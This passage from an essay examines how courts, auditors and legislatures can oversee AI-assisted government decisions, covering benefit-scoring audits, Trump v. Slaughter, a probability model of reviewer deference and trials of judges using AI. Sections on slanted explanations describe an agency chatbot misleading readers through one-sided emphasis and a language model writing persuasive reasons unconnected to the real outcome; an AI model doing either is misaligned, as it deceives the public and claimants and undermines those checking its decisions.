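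### A scoring system updated in July

Suppose the agency that refused the woman's disability claim, after a risk score sent it to a queue for extra proof, follows Caputo's proposals. The numbers here are invented. The agency plans to replace its scoring model on 1 July with one retrained on newer data. Staff first run both versions on the same 10,000 past claims. The old version flags 1,000 (10%) and the new one flags 1,400 (14%). Among the 2,000 claims based mainly on mental illness, the number flagged doubles from 240 to 480, while among the other 8,000 it rises from 760 to 920. The agency had decided in advance that a change of more than two percentage points in the overall rate would be material, so it has to publish a notice.

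The claimant sees that notice, which warns that more people with mental illness will have to send extra proof. She learns from her refusal letter that a score led to the request for proof, which document was missing and how to appeal. She does not see the model. If she sues, her lawyer receives the dossier, and the court can let her expert examine the supplier's confidential material, provided the expert keeps it secret.

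The auditor sees far more, including both versions of the model, the test claims and the results for people who were never flagged. She asks experienced examiners to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the scores. If they find that almost all the newly flagged people with mental illness were eligible, then the update has mainly added paperwork for people entitled to the money. The auditor may be able to trace the cause, perhaps to training data in which such claimants had often missed deadlines.

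The judge sees the change log, the comparison of the two versions, the public notice and the auditor's report. From these she can tell whether the audited version scored this claim, whether the agency applied its own threshold, and what it did about the doubled rate. If the agency installed the update without announcing it or ignored the auditor, she could suspend the new version and order staff to reconsider the claims flagged since July. Caputo generally prefers targeted orders like these, because cancelling every decision the system had touched could leave thousands of people uncertain about claims that had been decided correctly.

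A clean audit would not settle the woman's own case. A system that wrongly flags 3% of 20,000 claims a month still gets 600 wrong, and each person affected needs an ordinary appeal on the facts. Testing can show that a system does what the agency wants, but not that the law allows it. Even if ChatGPT had sorted the humanities grants without error by their connection to DEI, cancelling them would still have been unconstitutional.

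### Slanted explanations

The agency that made a decision would often also run the tool that explains it. Caputo himself warns that a chatbot answering questions about a proposed rule could mislead readers without stating anything false, by dwelling on the benefits, passing quickly over the costs and describing the alternatives weakly. Readers might trust it more than a press release because it seems neutral. He would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, have a reviewer sample the chatbot's answers, and let people sue over a slanted explanation.

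One reviewer Caputo suggests is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office. It might catch a department that was misleading the White House, but it would be a poor check on one that was misleading the public with the White House's approval. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the reviewer must be institutionally separate from the AI system that made the decision, and explanations need the same separation. Caputo also suggests that Congress's own support agencies build tools for questioning agency records. A committee could then avoid relying on the agency's chatbot, but its tool could still read only the documents the agency had put in the record.

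Letters about individual cases raise a similar problem. A language model can write a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with the outcome, and an agency might like letters that discourage appeals. Caputo replies that officials also give reasons that were not their real ones, and nobody can inspect an official's thinking. An auditor can at least test the reason given for an AI's score. If the letter attributes the woman's high score to a gap in her medical records, the auditor can fill in the gap, run the claim again and see whether the score falls. This works only if the agency has kept the version of the AI system that scored her.

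### Empty audits and unqualified auditors

By Caputo's own account, earlier reforms ended in defensive paperwork, and agencies could learn to write dossiers defensively too. *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 case about lead in petrol, is a warning. The majority accepted the EPA's procedure. The dissenting judges, whose opinion is on Justia, complained that the agency had put new studies in a public file without telling anyone which ones it would rely on, leaving others to sift through "hundreds of pounds of poorly indexed paper". By their count, only one of the 24 submissions in the final 60 days seriously criticised the agency's new account of the health evidence. Today an AI tool could search such a file in minutes, which supports Caputo's case, but the search would not show which studies the officials meant to use.

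Brookings looked for the risk information that current rules require and found that many US agencies had not even compiled it. If courts deferred to audits, agencies would at least have a reason to compile it, because those without it would lose an advantage in court.

Caputo's main answer to this worry is that AI might keep the cost of oversight from rising as fast as the complexity of government. He thinks earlier reforms failed because oversight costs rose at least that fast. Checking work generally costs less than producing it, and one evaluation can cover thousands of decisions. He accepts that if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the models, his dossier will just add a layer of procedure and the proposal will have failed, but he offers no cost data to show whether this is likely.

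Caputo's argument about reuse is convincing for a scoring system, because the same 10,000 test claims can be used to check every update. It is weaker for decisions an agency makes once, and it is doubtful that checking takes much less work when an examiner has to read the same medical file as the official who first decided the claim. Caputo expects AI to take over some of the checking, and hopes that researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's reasoning directly. He admits that this part is speculative.

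Audits still need competent auditors. *The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) holds that courts must be able, "both technically and methodologically", to examine whether an algorithm is reliable and what data trained it. Caputo thinks judges would struggle to do that, and he concedes that they cannot tell whether a dossier is accurate. His scheme therefore moves the need for expertise from the judge to the auditor. This still helps, since one good team per system is easier to find than an expert for every courtroom. But the team probably has to be about as good as the agency's own staff on the questions it tests.

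He would combine three kinds of auditor. Units inside each agency would know the systems well but might share their colleagues' blind spots. The Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general would check the systems from further away, and a central office would focus on those with the most serious effects. He says the outside auditors need more technical staff. Of these auditors, only the Government Accountability Office is clearly outside the executive.

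Judges can check auditors without much technical knowledge by looking at results. If auditors keep approving a system and appeal tribunals keep reversing its refusals, something is wrong with the audits. Caputo makes the general point that one can test the whole chain of trust against outcomes. Appeals are an imperfect measure because people who give up are not counted, so auditors would also need to re-examine some refusals that nobody contested.

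### The will to use them

Caputo doesn't claim that better tools would make a reluctant legislature act. Members of Congress may avoid oversight because it could hurt them politically, or because they would rather blame an agency for an unpopular result than correct it.

But when checking takes less work, fewer people have to be willing to do it. One member's office, or a few opposition members of a parliament, could examine a record that now takes a committee's whole staff. In Arkansas, pressure from six or seven disabled claimants and their legal aid lawyers was enough to stop the algorithm for a time. With a dossier, they could have challenged the way it calculated their hours as well as the notice. Congress would still need a willing majority to pass the law requiring dossiers, but only once. After that, claimants could enforce the law in court even if most members had lost interest.

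## The case for stronger executive control and lighter outside checks

Rozenshtein and Caputo would both give outsiders more ability to check AI-assisted decisions. Other lawyers and officials think the executive already answers to too many unelected people. They want an elected president or government to control everyone who carries out the law, and they consider the delay from outside review a harm in itself. Most of their arguments predate AI but apply directly to it, because somebody has to decide which systems an agency uses and take the blame when one goes wrong.

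### Knowing whom to blame

Unitary executive theory starts from the first sentence of Article II of the US Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a president. One person can't do all the work, so officers do most of it on the president's behalf. The theory holds that the president must be able to dismiss these officers, because otherwise they could use presidential power against the president's wishes.

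The most authoritative recent statement of this view is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relies heavily on Alexander Hamilton, who argued in 1788 that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each member can blame the others and voters can't tell whom to punish. Charles Pinckney, another of the Constitution's framers, thought that a strong council would thwart a president and that a president with a weak one would "shelter himself under their sanction". James Madison wanted a "chain of dependence" in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the public. Roberts writes that people then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when power is used badly.

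Suppose a president campaigns on speeding up disability claims with AI, and the officials who run the benefits agency refuse to install the system. Voters who wanted it can't remove those officials. If the officials have fixed terms and legal protection from dismissal, the president can't remove them either, and he can truthfully say that he didn't cause the delay.

Defenders of the theory also doubt that officials protected from the president are neutral experts. Roberts quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which said that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority but wrote separately, gives the example of William Humphrey, a former congressman who joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. Humphrey had close ties to lumber companies that the commission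 had investigated, and Gorsuch thinks Humphrey got the job mainly because of party loyalty.

Parliamentary government rests on a similar idea, since ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do. But parliament holds British ministers responsible even though they generally can't dismiss civil servants at will, so clear responsibility doesn't always require the power to fire everyone.

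### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to prevent unfair competition. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of these, but said their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. A district court ordered the government to let her do her job, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had ruled.

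The lower courts had followed a precedent about the same agency. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, who died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, and that its members exercised "no part of the executive power". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied that decision broadly to uphold similar protections against removal on other boards.

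On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Roberts wrote that the FTC makes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. He classed all of this as executive power and concluded that the people who exercise it must be "removable by the President at will". The majority said later cases had left little of *Humphrey's Executor*, and overruled the rest.

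The ruling leaves several questions open. Roberts did not define the outer limits of executive power, and he noted that some offices created by Congress may hold no executive power. He said the decision did not settle the position of the Federal Reserve, which may belong to a separate historical tradition, or of judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion, so these reservations have only five votes. Texas Standard reported that on the same day the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. That ruling was narrow. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case.

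The position of ordinary civil servants is also unclear. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority used "exceptionally broad" language and mentioned no exception for them, although other precedents protect them. Gorsuch notes that the administration had already removed dismissal protections from "tens of thousands" of additional posts through a 2026 rule that classed them as policy-related.

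Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that impeachment is the only way of dismissing officials that the Constitution mentions. She argued that even the English Crown had to accept Parliament's limits on its power to remove officers, and that Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887 with the agreement of presidents from both parties. The majority relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 accepted that presidents could dismiss department heads. Sotomayor thought that Congress had only recognized the power, without ruling out limits on it.

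In dissent, Sotomayor accepts that accountability to the president has value but says the Constitution also protects continuity and impartiality. Presidents could already choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss commissioners who did their jobs badly, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. She adds that a president who can fire commissioners at will can get round the rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

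### The costs of delay

Defenders of executive control also want decisions made quickly. Hamilton thought a single executive could act with "secrecy" and "dispatch", and George Washington had complained during the Revolutionary War that committees delayed everything. The Environmental Protection Agency spent three years working on one pollution number, which suggests that modern procedures can be slow too.

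Slow proceedings also burden the people caught up in them. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes the case of Leachco, a small Oklahoma company and one of the foundation's clients. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose members were protected from dismissal, pursued the company for four years over an alleged product hazard. After a full trial, an administrative judge sided with Leachco. The commission cancelled the ruling so that later defendants couldn't use it, and eventually dropped the case. The foundation argues that letting the president remove commissioners would restore some control "to the President and, through him, to the People".

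Leachco's experience shows that an agency can abuse its independence, though the foundation is not a neutral source. It is less clear that a president with the power to fire the commissioners would have helped, because he or she might never have heard of a dispute over one small company's product. The finding in Leachco's favour came from a judge.

Delaying the use of AI can also mean going without something useful. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, told agencies to adopt AI faster. It also sets out the "principal basis" test and the safeguards for high-impact uses. Even Rozenshtein gives examples of what AI can do for the executive. He says that Project Maven, a Defense Department programme for analysing video, lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. Automated systems at the federal cybersecurity agency block more than a billion suspicious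 connection requests a year, too many for people to approve one at a time.

Overseers are also more likely to notice harm caused by a system an agency uses than harm caused by the lack of one. If a tool would cut the wait for disability payments by two months, every month spent reviewing it leaves claimants waiting longer, but none of them will complain to an ombudsman about software they have never heard of. This is a good reason to make reviews quick and match them to the risk.

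But US oversight probably hasn't caused much of the delay so far. Brookings found that agencies put most of their high-impact systems into operation without all the required risk information, so they were evidently not waiting to complete it. Governments also adopt software slowly for other reasons, such as old computer systems and slow purchasing. And the argument from delay applies mainly to checks that an agency must pass before it acts. A requirement to log decisions for auditors to examine later might take some work to set up but needn't delay each claim.

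Rozenshtein expects presidents to use competition with China to resist even that. The administration's AI Action Plan sets "unquestioned … technological dominance" as a goal, and he thinks an arms race could become a permanent emergency in which presidents can always argue that Congress is too slow and that disclosure would help the enemy. Some disclosures would help an enemy, which is a reason to keep certain records from the public but not from a cleared auditor.

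### Decisions that voters never see

The argument from elections works only if voters can connect what happened to them with the person responsible. A woman who is refused a disability benefit can't do that if her letter doesn't mention the risk score that triggered extra checks on her claim. She might blame the post, herself or the official who signed the letter.

Even if she knew, her vote would be a weak way to correct the error. If the scoring system wrongly flags 600 people a month, that makes 28,800 people over a four-year presidential term, or about one for every 5,000 Americans who vote in a presidential election. Those wrongly flagged also have to weigh the error against the economy, abortion, wars and everything else on which they judge a president. A president in his second term can't run again, though his party can still lose votes.

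A defender could reply that voters don't need to see every decision. Journalists and opposition politicians can turn a few bad cases into a scandal, and a president who fears one has a reason to fix the system first. Elections often work as a check in this way, but only if somebody finds the bad cases. In a passage that the U.S. Supreme Court majority quotes, Hamilton named two protections that a single executive gives the public: the restraint of public opinion and the chance to discover misconduct "with facility and clearness". A risk score that nobody outside the agency can see prevents the public from discovering misconduct that way, however few people are in charge.

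None of this is a good reason to free officials from presidential control. A protected commission could hide a scoring system just as easily, and voters would have no way to remove its members even if they found out. The difficulty with elections supports disclosure and outside audit more than it supports independent commissions. Voters can't punish what they don't know about, so anyone who takes the electoral argument seriously should want both disclosure and outside audit.

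### When presidential control is complete

No president has been able to fully use the power that unitary executive theory describes. Rozenshtein thinks AI would make that control technologically feasible by applying the president's preferences throughout the bureaucracy. The theory's defenders would then have to decide whether they still want the president to have complete control.

Some would argue that a president should have complete control of the executive branch. The Constitution gives the job of checking a president to Congress, the courts and voters, not to career officials who drag their feet. Those officials' resistance was a side effect of the government's size, and it could block good policies as easily as bad ones. A president with complete control would also have no excuses. James Iredell, defending the Constitution in 1788, boasted that the president would be "personally responsible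 for everything", and AI might finally make that realistic. Smith (2026) welcomes the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* as recognizing a power that belongs to "any president". By the same logic, each president would hand the system to a successor, perhaps from the other party.

The weak point in this answer is that control by a model may not be control by the president. The model could refuse a permit on the basis of a view he never formed. He could then take credit if the refusal was popular, or say the model had got his views wrong if it wasn't. Pinckney feared that a president would use a weak council in the same way. The government's lawyers have already tried something similar, blaming ChatGPT for the viewpoint discrimination in the humanities grants. The judge held the government responsible anyway, but voters have no such procedure for determining who made a decision.

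Unitary theorists could answer this without giving up their theory. They object to executive power in the hands of people the president can't dismiss, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on a model. They could therefore insist that a named officer answer for every decision a model makes, and that the president answer for the officer. That would add a human link to Madison's chain. Caputo's dossier, which identifies the officials responsible for each system, would supply the names. But an officer nominally responsible for a million decisions may not know about any of them, so naming an officer helps only if the officer has time to look at what the model is doing.

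In his concurrence, Gorsuch accepts that the president must control executive officers, but he says that electoral accountability is a good thing that "cannot be the only thing". Congress gave agencies broad powers to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents wouldn't control them, and the U.S. Supreme Court has now given the president control over those powers. He worries most about several agencies acting together. A business that the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but then face a new FTC rule, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for a new financial crime. Today that takes a lot of coordination between offices, which a shared AI system could make much easier.

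Gorsuch would reduce the executive's powers. He wants courts to stop Congress from handing over its lawmaking power, to demand clear authority for extraordinary regulations, and to send more disputes to independent judges and juries. This would limit what a president could do through AI where the law is vague, such as when the FTC defines an "unfair" practice. It would help much less with disability benefits, where the law already sets the criteria and the fault may lie in how a model applies them. Gorsuch also doubts that Congress can easily take its powers back. A simple majority can delegate a power, but a president will usually veto a bill that reclaims it, so Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

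### Checks inside and outside the executive

Few of these writers want a president without checks. Carrington's *The Obscurity Which Reigns* (2025), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists both the administrative state and the "imperial presidency" as violations of the separation of powers, and criticises Congress for giving its powers away. Roberts says that the president is "not all powerful" and cites the case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. On these points they could agree with Rozenshtein that Congress and the courts need to be stronger. They disagree with the other positions mainly over watchdogs, such as inspectors general, that were meant to sit inside the executive without answering fully to the president.

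The majority in the ruling said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore probably set up an independent office to examine agencies' AI systems and report back to it. If the same office could order a department to switch a system off, it would probably be exercising executive power, and the president could fire its head.

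Caputo would have judges defer to sound audits, but most of the auditors he proposes work in the executive branch. A president who controlled both an agency and its auditor could obtain a favourable audit and then ask a court to defer to it. A unitary theorist who wants strong courts could reply that judges should defer only to auditors the president can't fire. Under *Slaughter*, that mostly means auditors who work for Congress or the courts.

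## Does an overseer need to know as much as the executive?

An auditor who works for Congress may be safe from the president and still know far less than the agency she audits. How much this gap in knowledge matters depends on what she does when she and the agency disagree. If she has to choose between her own answer and the agency's, a simple mathematical argument implies that she should be at least as accurate as the agency. That argument mostly stops applying if she can send the case for a closer look instead.

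### The argument for parity

In a simple model, an agency and a reviewer each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant meets the medical test for a disability benefit. Before anyone opens the file, both answers are equally likely. The agency, with whatever AI it uses, is right with probability p, and the reviewer is right with probability q. Each is as reliable when the correct answer is yes as when it is no. Their mistakes are independent, so a case that misleads the agency is no more likely than any other to mislead the reviewer.

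They can disagree in two ways. The agency is right and the reviewer wrong with probability p(1 − q), and the reviewer is right and the agency wrong with probability q(1 − p). When they disagree, then, the probability that the agency is right is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

This is more than one half exactly when p(1 − q) is greater than q(1 − p). Multiplying out gives p − pq > q − pq, which simplifies to p > q. So if a reviewer only wants the largest number of correct decisions, she should defer to the agency whenever they disagree, even if she is only slightly less accurate.

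Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the agency is right in 18, only the reviewer is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. So when they disagree, the agency is right 69% of the time (18 of 26 cases). If the reviewer's judgment always prevails, 80 of the 100 decisions are right. If she always defers to the agency, 90 are right, but her review changes nothing.

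So an overseer who knows less seems to be either harmful or useless. AI makes this problem more pressing because it can change p quickly. If an agency went from 80% to 90% by installing a better model, a reviewer whose judgement had been as good as the agency's should then never overrule it, even though she had got no worse at her job.

### When a less accurate reviewer should still object

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the agency wants to approve a permit for a chemical plant and the reviewer would refuse it. Half of the 26 disagreements in the example are of this kind, and the agency is right in about 9 of those 13 and wrong in about 4. Blocking all 13 permits causes 9 wrong refusals and prevents 4 wrong approvals, so it is worth doing if a wrong approval does more than 9/4, or 2.25, times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Blocking is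 probably justified for a plant that might poison a town, even though the reviewer is probably mistaken.

The same ratio can favour the citizen. If the agency refuses a disability claim that the reviewer would approve, she should order payment when a wrong refusal is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong payment. Many people would think it is, since a claimant who is refused can lose her home, while the agency can try to recover an overpayment. Technical expertise doesn't settle how much worse one mistake is than the other, and legislatures already make that kind of choice when they decide who bears the burden of proof.

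How common each answer is also matters. If 800 of 1,000 claims are valid and the two accuracies stay the same, the agency wrongly refuses 80 valid claims, and the reviewer would grant 64 of those. It correctly refuses 180 invalid claims, and she would mistakenly grant 36 of those. She would reverse 100 refusals in total and be right about 64. But of the 160 claims that the agency pays and she would refuse, she is right about only 16. So she should reverse the refusals she disagrees with and leave payments alone. An agency that knew most claims were valid could make this correction itself by refusing less readily, but its model may have been trained on a caseload with more fraud.

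So far we have assumed that the agency is trying to get the answer right, but sometimes it has a reason not to. Suppose that 20% of cases involve a conflict of interest, perhaps because granting the claim would expose an earlier mistake, and that the agency is right in only 40% of these. Its overall accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as the reviewer's, so a disagreement no longer gives any reason to favour either of them.

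A reviewer who can recognise the conflicted cases does better still. If she defers to the executive in ordinary cases and follows her own judgement in conflicted ones, 88% of decisions are right, compared with 80% if either side always decided. Recognising a conflict takes knowledge of who gains from a decision, and an experienced legislator may have more of that than a data scientist. The weak point is the assumption that the reviewer is still right 80% of the time in conflicted cases. Officials have the most reason to withhold documents in those cases, so her accuracy would probably fall too.

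The calculation also assumes that each side gives only a yes or no, without saying how sure it is. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time on average might be right 95% of the time in the half of cases where she feels certain, and 65% in the rest. She should overrule an agency that is right 90% of the time when she is certain, and give way otherwise. Some experiments support combining judgements like this. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes tests in which adding people to teams of machines made the teams more accurate at recognising objects, even when the machines did better on average. Adding people also helped with forecasting in neuroscience, a task on which language models beat human experts, but only when the method used confidence ratings. The method requires people and machines to make different mistakes and to be more confident when they are more likely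 to be right. The second requirement is hard to meet in a benefits office, where staff seldom find out which of their refusals were wrong and so have little chance to learn when to trust their own judgement.

### Sending disagreements to an inquiry

A reviewer who disagrees with the agency can investigate further instead of choosing between its answer and her own. She can have someone examine the claimant again, get the original records or question the officials. In the main example, she would investigate 26 of the 100 cases, including 8 of the agency's 10 errors. If these investigations always found the truth, the number of correct decisions would rise from 90 to 98.

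The inquiry can make some mistakes and still improve on the agency's decisions. The 72 cases that the agency and the reviewer both got right stay right, so the total exceeds the agency's 90 if the inquiry gets more than 18 of the 26 disputed cases right, which is about 69%. That may be harder than it sounds, because disputed cases are often the difficult ones. But the inquiry has more time and evidence than either the agency or the reviewer had at the start.

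The reviewer's own expertise still makes a difference, as these figures for an agency that is right 90% of the time show:

| Reviewer's accuracy | Cases sent to inquiry, out of 100 | Agency errors among them, out of 10 | Share of inquiries that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 60% | 42 | 6 | 14% |
| 80% | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| 90% | 18 | 9 | 50% |

If a reviewer is right only half the time, her inquiries find errors no more often than a random sample would. As she improves, she catches more errors with fewer inquiries. Matching the agency's 90% accuracy is a threshold for overruling its decisions, but not for ordering inquiries into them. An overseer short of experts can therefore make up for it by ordering more inquiries, provided it has the money and the agency's other claimants can bear the delay. But with a reviewer who is right 60% of the time, 36 of the 42 inquiries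 would only confirm that the agency was right, and officials would have good grounds to complain.

### When both use the same model

All of this assumes that the agency and the reviewer make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that both ask the same AI model for advice, and that she makes all 10 of the agency's errors plus 10 of her own. She is still right 80% of the time. But she now disagrees with the agency in only 10 cases, and the agency is right in all of them, so her inquiries expose none of its errors.

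Their agreement also loses its value. With independent errors, they agreed in 74 cases and were right in 72 of them, or 97%, so a matching second opinion was reassuring. With shared errors, they agree in 90 cases and are right in 80 of them, or 89%, which is slightly worse than the agency's accuracy before any check.

More expertise doesn't guarantee that an overseer will find the executive's errors. If an agency and its overseer are both right 90% of the time and wrong about the same cases, the overseer will never find the agency's mistakes. In 100 decisions, an independent reviewer who is right only 70% of the time would expose 7 of the agency's 10 errors, although she would also send 27 of its 90 correct decisions to inquiry. An overseer can find only the mistakes it does not share with the executive, so its choice of model supplier affects what it can find.

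An overseer's model may still make the same mistakes as the agency's even if it comes from a different supplier, because companies train their models on much of the same text. An audit office could measure this overlap by running both systems on past cases with known answers and counting the cases both get wrong. Even different models will make the same mistake if they read the same incomplete file. If a summary omitted a specialist's letter and nobody kept the original, a second model cannot recover it. When a decision depends on medical evidence, a new examination gives the overseer a more independent check than another analysis of the agency's file.

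### What needs parity and what doesn't

An overseer that replaces the executive's answer with its own needs to know as much as the executive about that question, unless it has good reason to think that one kind of mistake is worse than the other, that one answer is much more common, or that the executive had something to gain. But most decisions involve several questions, and the comparison has to be made for each one. A judge who knows less medicine than a benefits agency may know much more about what the statute requires. The judge in the humanities grants case was the expert on whether cancelling grants for their viewpoint was constitutional, and she didn't need to understand how ChatGPT works to decide that it wasn't.

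An overseer can demand reasons, call for records or send a decision back without knowing as much as the executive, because it isn't replacing the executive's answer with its own. The agency may reconsider and reach the same result. Judges already check expert agencies this way. Caputo points out that to reach full parity by doing everything agencies do, Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely and would undermine its own purpose as a representative legislature.

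Suspending a decision falls in between. It temporarily overrides the executive, so a mistaken suspension does harm, but usually less than a mistaken final ruling. The ratio of the harm from wrongly intervening to the harm from wrongly holding back is a reasonable guide here too. A judge with modest technical knowledge can justify delaying a deportation for two weeks more easily than delaying a flood warning for two hours.

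Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar standard for individuals who supervise AI systems. They think a supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and the right intentions. Her knowledge can be incomplete if she can still recognise the risk and knows how to reduce it. Control includes being able to stay attentive, which a dull enough job may prevent. Their standard doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough, and this will differ between tasks. For a reviewer who selects cases for inquiry, a legislature can use the table to think about how much is enough by deciding what share of errors it wants to catch and how many wasted inquiries it will pay for.

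Defenders of parity can still fairly reply that an overseer who can demand reasons but can't evaluate them may accept anything well written. She may also read the agency's conclusion before forming her own, and then her mistakes are no longer independent of the agency's. Automation bias would have much the same effect as if she and the agency used the same model. How serious this is depends on how people respond to a machine's advice.

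### A judge with and without risk scores

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence from a real court, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The trial covered 1,891 cases and randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

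Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can see how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Randomisation partly solves this because the two groups of cases should contain about the same proportion of people who would offend if released. The researchers could therefore compare how often each kind of mistake occurred with and without the recommendation, even though they couldn't count every mistake in either group.

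The recommendations did not make the judge significantly more accurate at predicting new crimes, but they did influence the judge's decisions a little. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30%) when the judge had not seen it, and in 232 of 948 (24%) when the judge had (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues 2024, a preprint of the same study). The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the recommendation seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to post cash bail than on how many.

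This is mild reliance, and following the formula in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The researchers also had Llama 3, an open-weight language model, decide from the same inputs, and it too was harsher than the judge. They then used a calculation like the one for the chemical plant and found that the judge's decisions were clearly preferable to the formula's if imposing cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend. Below that ratio, the data did not favour either.

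So the judge was right not to follow the formula every time, but the judge was also more accurate than the formula. The parity claim is about cases where the AI is more accurate than the overseer, and the trial can't show what happens then. The formula is also very simple, Llama 3 is far behind current models, and the results are interim and from a single county. In addition, the judge was making the decision rather than reviewing someone else's, as an overseer does.

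An overseer could reasonably ask for a trial like the one in Dane County before it gives way to an agency's system. Nobody there could have known from the judge's ordinary caseload whether the formula or the judge was more accurate, and the same is true of most government decisions. An agency that refuses a claim, for example, rarely learns whether the person was entitled to the money. This makes it hard to apply the rule that the less accurate party should give way, and an executive that wants deference has an incentive to overstate its own accuracy.

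Other evidence from courts supports this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found large gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and how this varies between judges and settings. The average effect could be small even if some judges follow every score and others ignore the scores entirely.

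### Training, experience and pressure

Judges can come to rely more heavily on much newer tools, because they can ask a chatbot for an entire legal argument. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, a short article on an AI news site, summarises a randomised trial of 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 courts. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant based on GPT-4 that searches Pakistani laws and rulings, and six 90-minute lectures on what it does well and how to check it. A second group got JudgeGPT and a general seminar on technology and law. A control group got only the seminar.

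Judges who received the targeted training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who attended the general seminar. They used it more for editing and summarising and less for broad legal questions, on which language models are more likely to invent things. They became more likely to reach the decision themselves and have the AI write it up. In about a fifth of all requests, judges asked it to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own. The quality of rulings held steady or rose slightly, and appeals fell slightly.

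Nine hours of lectures changed how judges relied on AI without making them experts in it. This suggests that knowing where a tool fails can matter more than knowing how it works. But JudgeGPT was the judges' own assistant, so the trial did not test whether training helps a judge find an error in a system that a ministry is defending. If a judge decides first and then has AI supply the argument, the judge may have reached the decision independently but published reasons that are not really their own.

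Expertise can also lead people to rely on AI too little. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's when estimating or forecasting. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An expert overseer might reject a good system because she trusts her own experience. Most of the tasks were short and had no political consequences, so the findings are weak evidence of how often inspectors general or judges would do this, but they are a reason not to assume that hiring experts will fix errors of reliance.

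People can be selective about which advice they follow, too. In one pair of experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If officials behave this way, their right to override a system may protect some people better than others. An audit of the system alone would miss this, so auditors would have to compare which recommendations officials accept for different groups of people. The experiments involved imaginary teachers, so they can't establish how common the pattern is in a real agency, where staff know their cases and may have to explain their decisions to a supervisor.

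Working conditions also affect how much people rely on machines. According to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision has reduced it. Judges and committees usually have to defend their decisions in public, which should help, but a tribunal with a long backlog faces the kind of time pressure that can lead people to accept the score without questioning it.

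### Rules that require a human to watch

Many laws deal with the risk of AI error by requiring a person to supervise the system or make the final decision. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and criticised this approach. According to Sterz and colleagues, critics such as Green argue that there is little evidence that people and AI systems together reliably make better decisions than either would alone. People miss errors because they trust the system too much, or override correct outputs because they trust it too little. Training and confidence scores have helped in some cases but not others. Human oversight may then mainly make a flawed system look legitimate.

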